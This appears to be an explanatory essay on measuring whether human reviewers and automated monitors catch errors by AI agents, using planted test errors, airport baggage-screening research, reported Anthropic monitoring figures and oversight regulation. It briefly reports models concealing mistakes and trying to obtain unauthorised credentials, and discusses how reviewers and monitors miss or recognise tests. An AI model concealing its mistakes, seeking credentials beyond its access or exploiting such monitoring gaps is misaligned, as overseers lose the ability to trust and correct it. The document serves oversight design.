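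Reviewers should know that tests take place, but not which items are tests. In 2021, the Linux maintainers banned the University of Minnesota from contributing after its researchers submitted deliberately flawed changes to see whether the maintainers would accept them. The maintainers had not agreed to the test, and they then had to recheck the university's other contributions.

After each decision, the reviewer learns whether the booking was a test and whether they judged it correctly. Recording where a failed review went wrong also helps. A reviewer who never opened the host's message may need a display that puts the message beside the booking, while one who read it and misunderstood the date needs different help.

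### What airports have learned

Airports test their baggage screeners with threat image projection. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag, and the screener presses a button if they suspect a threat. The system immediately tells them whether it had added one. The UK regulates the practice for cabin baggage. The British defence contractor QinetiQ says in *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)* that it has supported the practice for more than 20 years.

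The best evidence on how well this measures detection comes from a European airport. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners over four years. The software added a threat to 2.9% of bags. The researchers compared the screeners' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items in their baggage. Screeners with higher scores also did better in the covert tests. A score one standard deviation higher went with about 1.5 times the odds of finding the smuggled item.

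However, the scores overstated how well screeners performed. They found 79% of the smuggled items, a lower share than of the projected ones. Buser and colleagues therefore caution that someone who catches 90% of projected threats shouldn't be expected to catch 90% of real ones. A seeded test of people who review agents could have the same weakness, so its score is safer for comparing teams or approval screens than for predicting how many real errors will get through.

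It is less clear whether projected threats make screeners better at their job. Airports hope they do, because people often miss rare targets and real bombs are extremely rare. The average score at this airport rose over the four years, but the screeners may simply have become familiar with the images. Training, experience and the selection of new staff could also have contributed, and the study had no comparison group working without projected threats.

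Signal detection theory suggests that planting errors would lead reviewers to catch more dangerous actions but also to reject more safe ones. The imaginary reviewer who considers a missed danger ten times as bad as a wrong rejection (with d' = 2) catches only 10% of dangerous actions when they make up 0.1% of requests. If planted errors raised that share to 3%, and the reviewer took them as seriously as real ones, the catch rate would rise to about 66%, but the share of safe actions rejected would also rise, from 0.05% to about 5.6%. Both rates might fall again if the organisation stopped testing, so a score from one month of tests is weak evidence of how well reviewers do in months without them.

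### How many planted errors are enough?

A perfect score on a short test is weaker evidence than it looks. If a reviewer's true miss rate is m, the chance of catching n planted errors in a row is:

(1 − m)ⁿ

A reviewer who misses 9.5% of errors still has a 5% chance of catching 30 in a row. So, at the usual 95% confidence level, a reviewer who catches all 30 may be missing almost one error in ten.

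Comparing two groups takes more tests. Suppose the company wants to know whether a new approval screen raises the catch rate from p₁ to p₂, and p̄ is the average of the two. The number of planted errors it needs for each screen is about:

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size.

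| What the company wants to establish | Planted errors needed |
|---|---|
| The miss rate is below 10% | 29, all caught |
| The miss rate is below 1% | 299, all caught |
| A catch rate of 40% differs from one of 80% | 23 in each group |
| A catch rate of 40% differs from one of 60% | 97 in each group |
| A catch rate of 50% differs from one of 60% | 388 in each group |

These numbers are right only if every test is independent. If three reviewers take all the tests, or many of the errors are variations on one mistake, the company needs more tests.

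If three reviewers each check 50 bookings a day and 2% of those are planted errors, they take 15 tests a week between them. Telling a 40% catch rate from a 60% one requires 194 tests in total, which would take about 13 weeks. If each error takes half an hour to write and check, preparation takes about 97 hours. That is a lot of work for a small travel team but not for a bank whose reviewers approve large transfers.

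Scoring individuals takes much longer. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects skill rather than luck. They recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 if a score has consequences for the person, such as compulsory retraining. At the airport, reaching that level took an average of 214 projected threats per screener in each half-year. In the final half-year it took 324, because most screeners scored so highly that it was hard to tell them apart. That half-year, 82% of screeners hadn't seen enough threats. At one test a day, a travel reviewer would need about 43 working weeks to reach 214. The number could be quite different for people who review agents, since it depends on how much their skills vary. Still, a manager who disciplines someone over five missed tests is mostly responding to chance.

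A catch rate also gives a rough estimate of how many real errors got through. If reviewers catch 60% of the planted errors and stop 30 real ones in the same period, there were probably about 50 real errors, of which they missed 20. The estimate holds only if the real errors are as easy to find as the planted ones.

### Recognisable tests and unexpected errors

Reviewers can learn to spot the tests instead of the errors. According to Buser and colleagues, screeners at one international airport thought about a third of the projected images looked unrealistic. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger also warn that artificial-looking images could undermine the method. Reviewers might recognise a planted booking because its traveller isn't in the staff directory, or because tests always arrive on Monday morning.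 The company can check for this by comparing catch rates on new and reused errors, and by asking reviewers to guess which items were tests.

The airport in the study replaced at least 10% of its images every year. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing more of the easy images when the average score approaches 90%. They also advise keeping covert tests, partly because a screener who learns that a suspicious bag contains no projected threat may wrongly assume that the bag is safe. A travel reviewer who sees the message "this was not a test" could make the same mistake, so the message should make clear that the booking still needs checking.

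Errors that nobody thought to plant are harder to test for. Few people at Anthropic would have planted an illegal onion contract, and a team that caught 95% of wrong dates and prices could still have approved one. The company could ask people outside the team to write some of the planted errors, and add any real mistakes it discovers late to the test. It could also give an expert plenty of time to re-check a random sample of approved work, which can reveal kinds of error that nobody anticipated. The expert will miss some errors too, so the number found is a minimum.

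The tests also go out of date. Help Net Security points out that a new model behaves differently as soon as it goes live, while the monitoring software keeps applying rules written for the old one. Human reviewers can have the same trouble, because the agent may no longer make the mistakes they have learned to expect.

### What AI companies report about their own oversight

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes that AI developers report how well they oversee their own agents. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) lists the three measures as coverage (how much of the agents' activity the company monitors), latency (how long review takes) and escalation rate (how often the monitoring flags something).

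Anthropic also published its own values, for a month in which about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* report them:

| What Anthropic measured | Value for August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Actions that pass through an automated monitor before they run | 100% |
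| Time this check takes | Usually seconds |
| Decisions that the monitor blocked | About 1 in 47,000, out of more than 1 billion |
| Transcripts that a second monitor flagged afterwards | 1 to 2 per 1,000, or roughly 100,000 a week |
| Cases passed to people | About 50 a week |

If the last two rows cover the same work, the second monitor reads 50 to 100 million transcripts a week and people see about 50 of them, or one in every one to two million. That may be enough if the software picks out the right 50. But the number people see could depend on how many cases staff have time to read, so a steady 50 a week wouldn't show that the number of serious cases was steady.

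None of the three measures counts the harmful actions that the monitors missed. A block rate of one in 47,000 comes to about 21,000 blocked decisions in the month. If all the blocks were correct, the monitors caught about 85% of harmful actions if the agents attempted 25,000, but about 2% if they attempted a million. Coverage would be 100% in both cases. Anthropic could narrow this range by planting harmful actions in the stream and publishing the share caught by each monitor and by the human reviewers at the end of the process.

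Help Net Security describes companies gradually removing monitoring rules that have never flagged anything real. Such a rule may be useless, or it may work but have had nothing to catch. A seeded test would also help here, because planting an example of the behaviour the rule is meant to flag would show whether it works.

Other developers publish less comparable information. OpenAI says it monitors about 99.9% of its internal coding agents' traffic, with review about 30 minutes later, according to Help Net Security. In the same week as Anthropic's post, OpenAI disclosed six incidents of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models, including concealed mistakes and attempts to get unauthorised credentials. Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* notes that this reporting is voluntary and has no common industry standard. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale* (Srikumar and Nguyen,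 2026) mentions that Google DeepMind has published a roadmap for monitoring its internal agents. Neither coverage figures nor lists of discovered incidents show what share of problems review catches.

Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems and data comparable to what its own risk teams have. These evaluators would be well placed to run seeded tests, because a company that writes its own test errors can easily make them too obvious.

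### Does any rule require proof that reviewers catch errors?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as one that ranks job applicants, and probably wouldn't cover an agent that only books flights. The developer of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand its limits, detect problems, override its output and stop it. The system must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness is a modest goal, since telling people to be careful did little to prevent it in earlier research.

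Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. It doesn't require the organisation to measure how many errors they catch. The word "effectively" in Article 14 allows a stricter reading. Article 9 requires developers to test high-risk systems against metrics set in advance, but doesn't specify that these tests must include the people who oversee the system.

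One group at Langer and colleagues' seminar suggested comparing a system's performance with and without human oversight, which would show whether the reviewers improve the outcome. The legal working group concluded that legal criteria alone can't determine whether oversight is effective, because someone has to judge how much is enough, and it called for technical standards to guide organisations.

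The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which leaves time to write such standards. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the duties now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as machinery.

In Singapore, the Monetary Authority's guidelines tell financial firms to match their controls to the risk. A separate framework gives more detailed guidance on authorising agents' actions, recording them and escalating them to a person. In the Business Times opinion piece, the writer says no single formula determines whether a human checkpoint works, and argues that banks need evidence of where intervention catches serious problems and where it only adds delay. This is the writer's recommendation, not a description of the authority's requirements.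 California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and report catastrophic risks from using those models internally, which is also different from measuring a reviewer's catch rate.

Buser and colleagues report that the EU has a rule much closer to this for airports, which requires extra training for screeners who score below a threshold on projected threats. A similar rule for AI agents would be harder to write, because any airport can test its screeners with a picture of a gun, but a mishandled refund tests only reviewers who know that company's refund policy.
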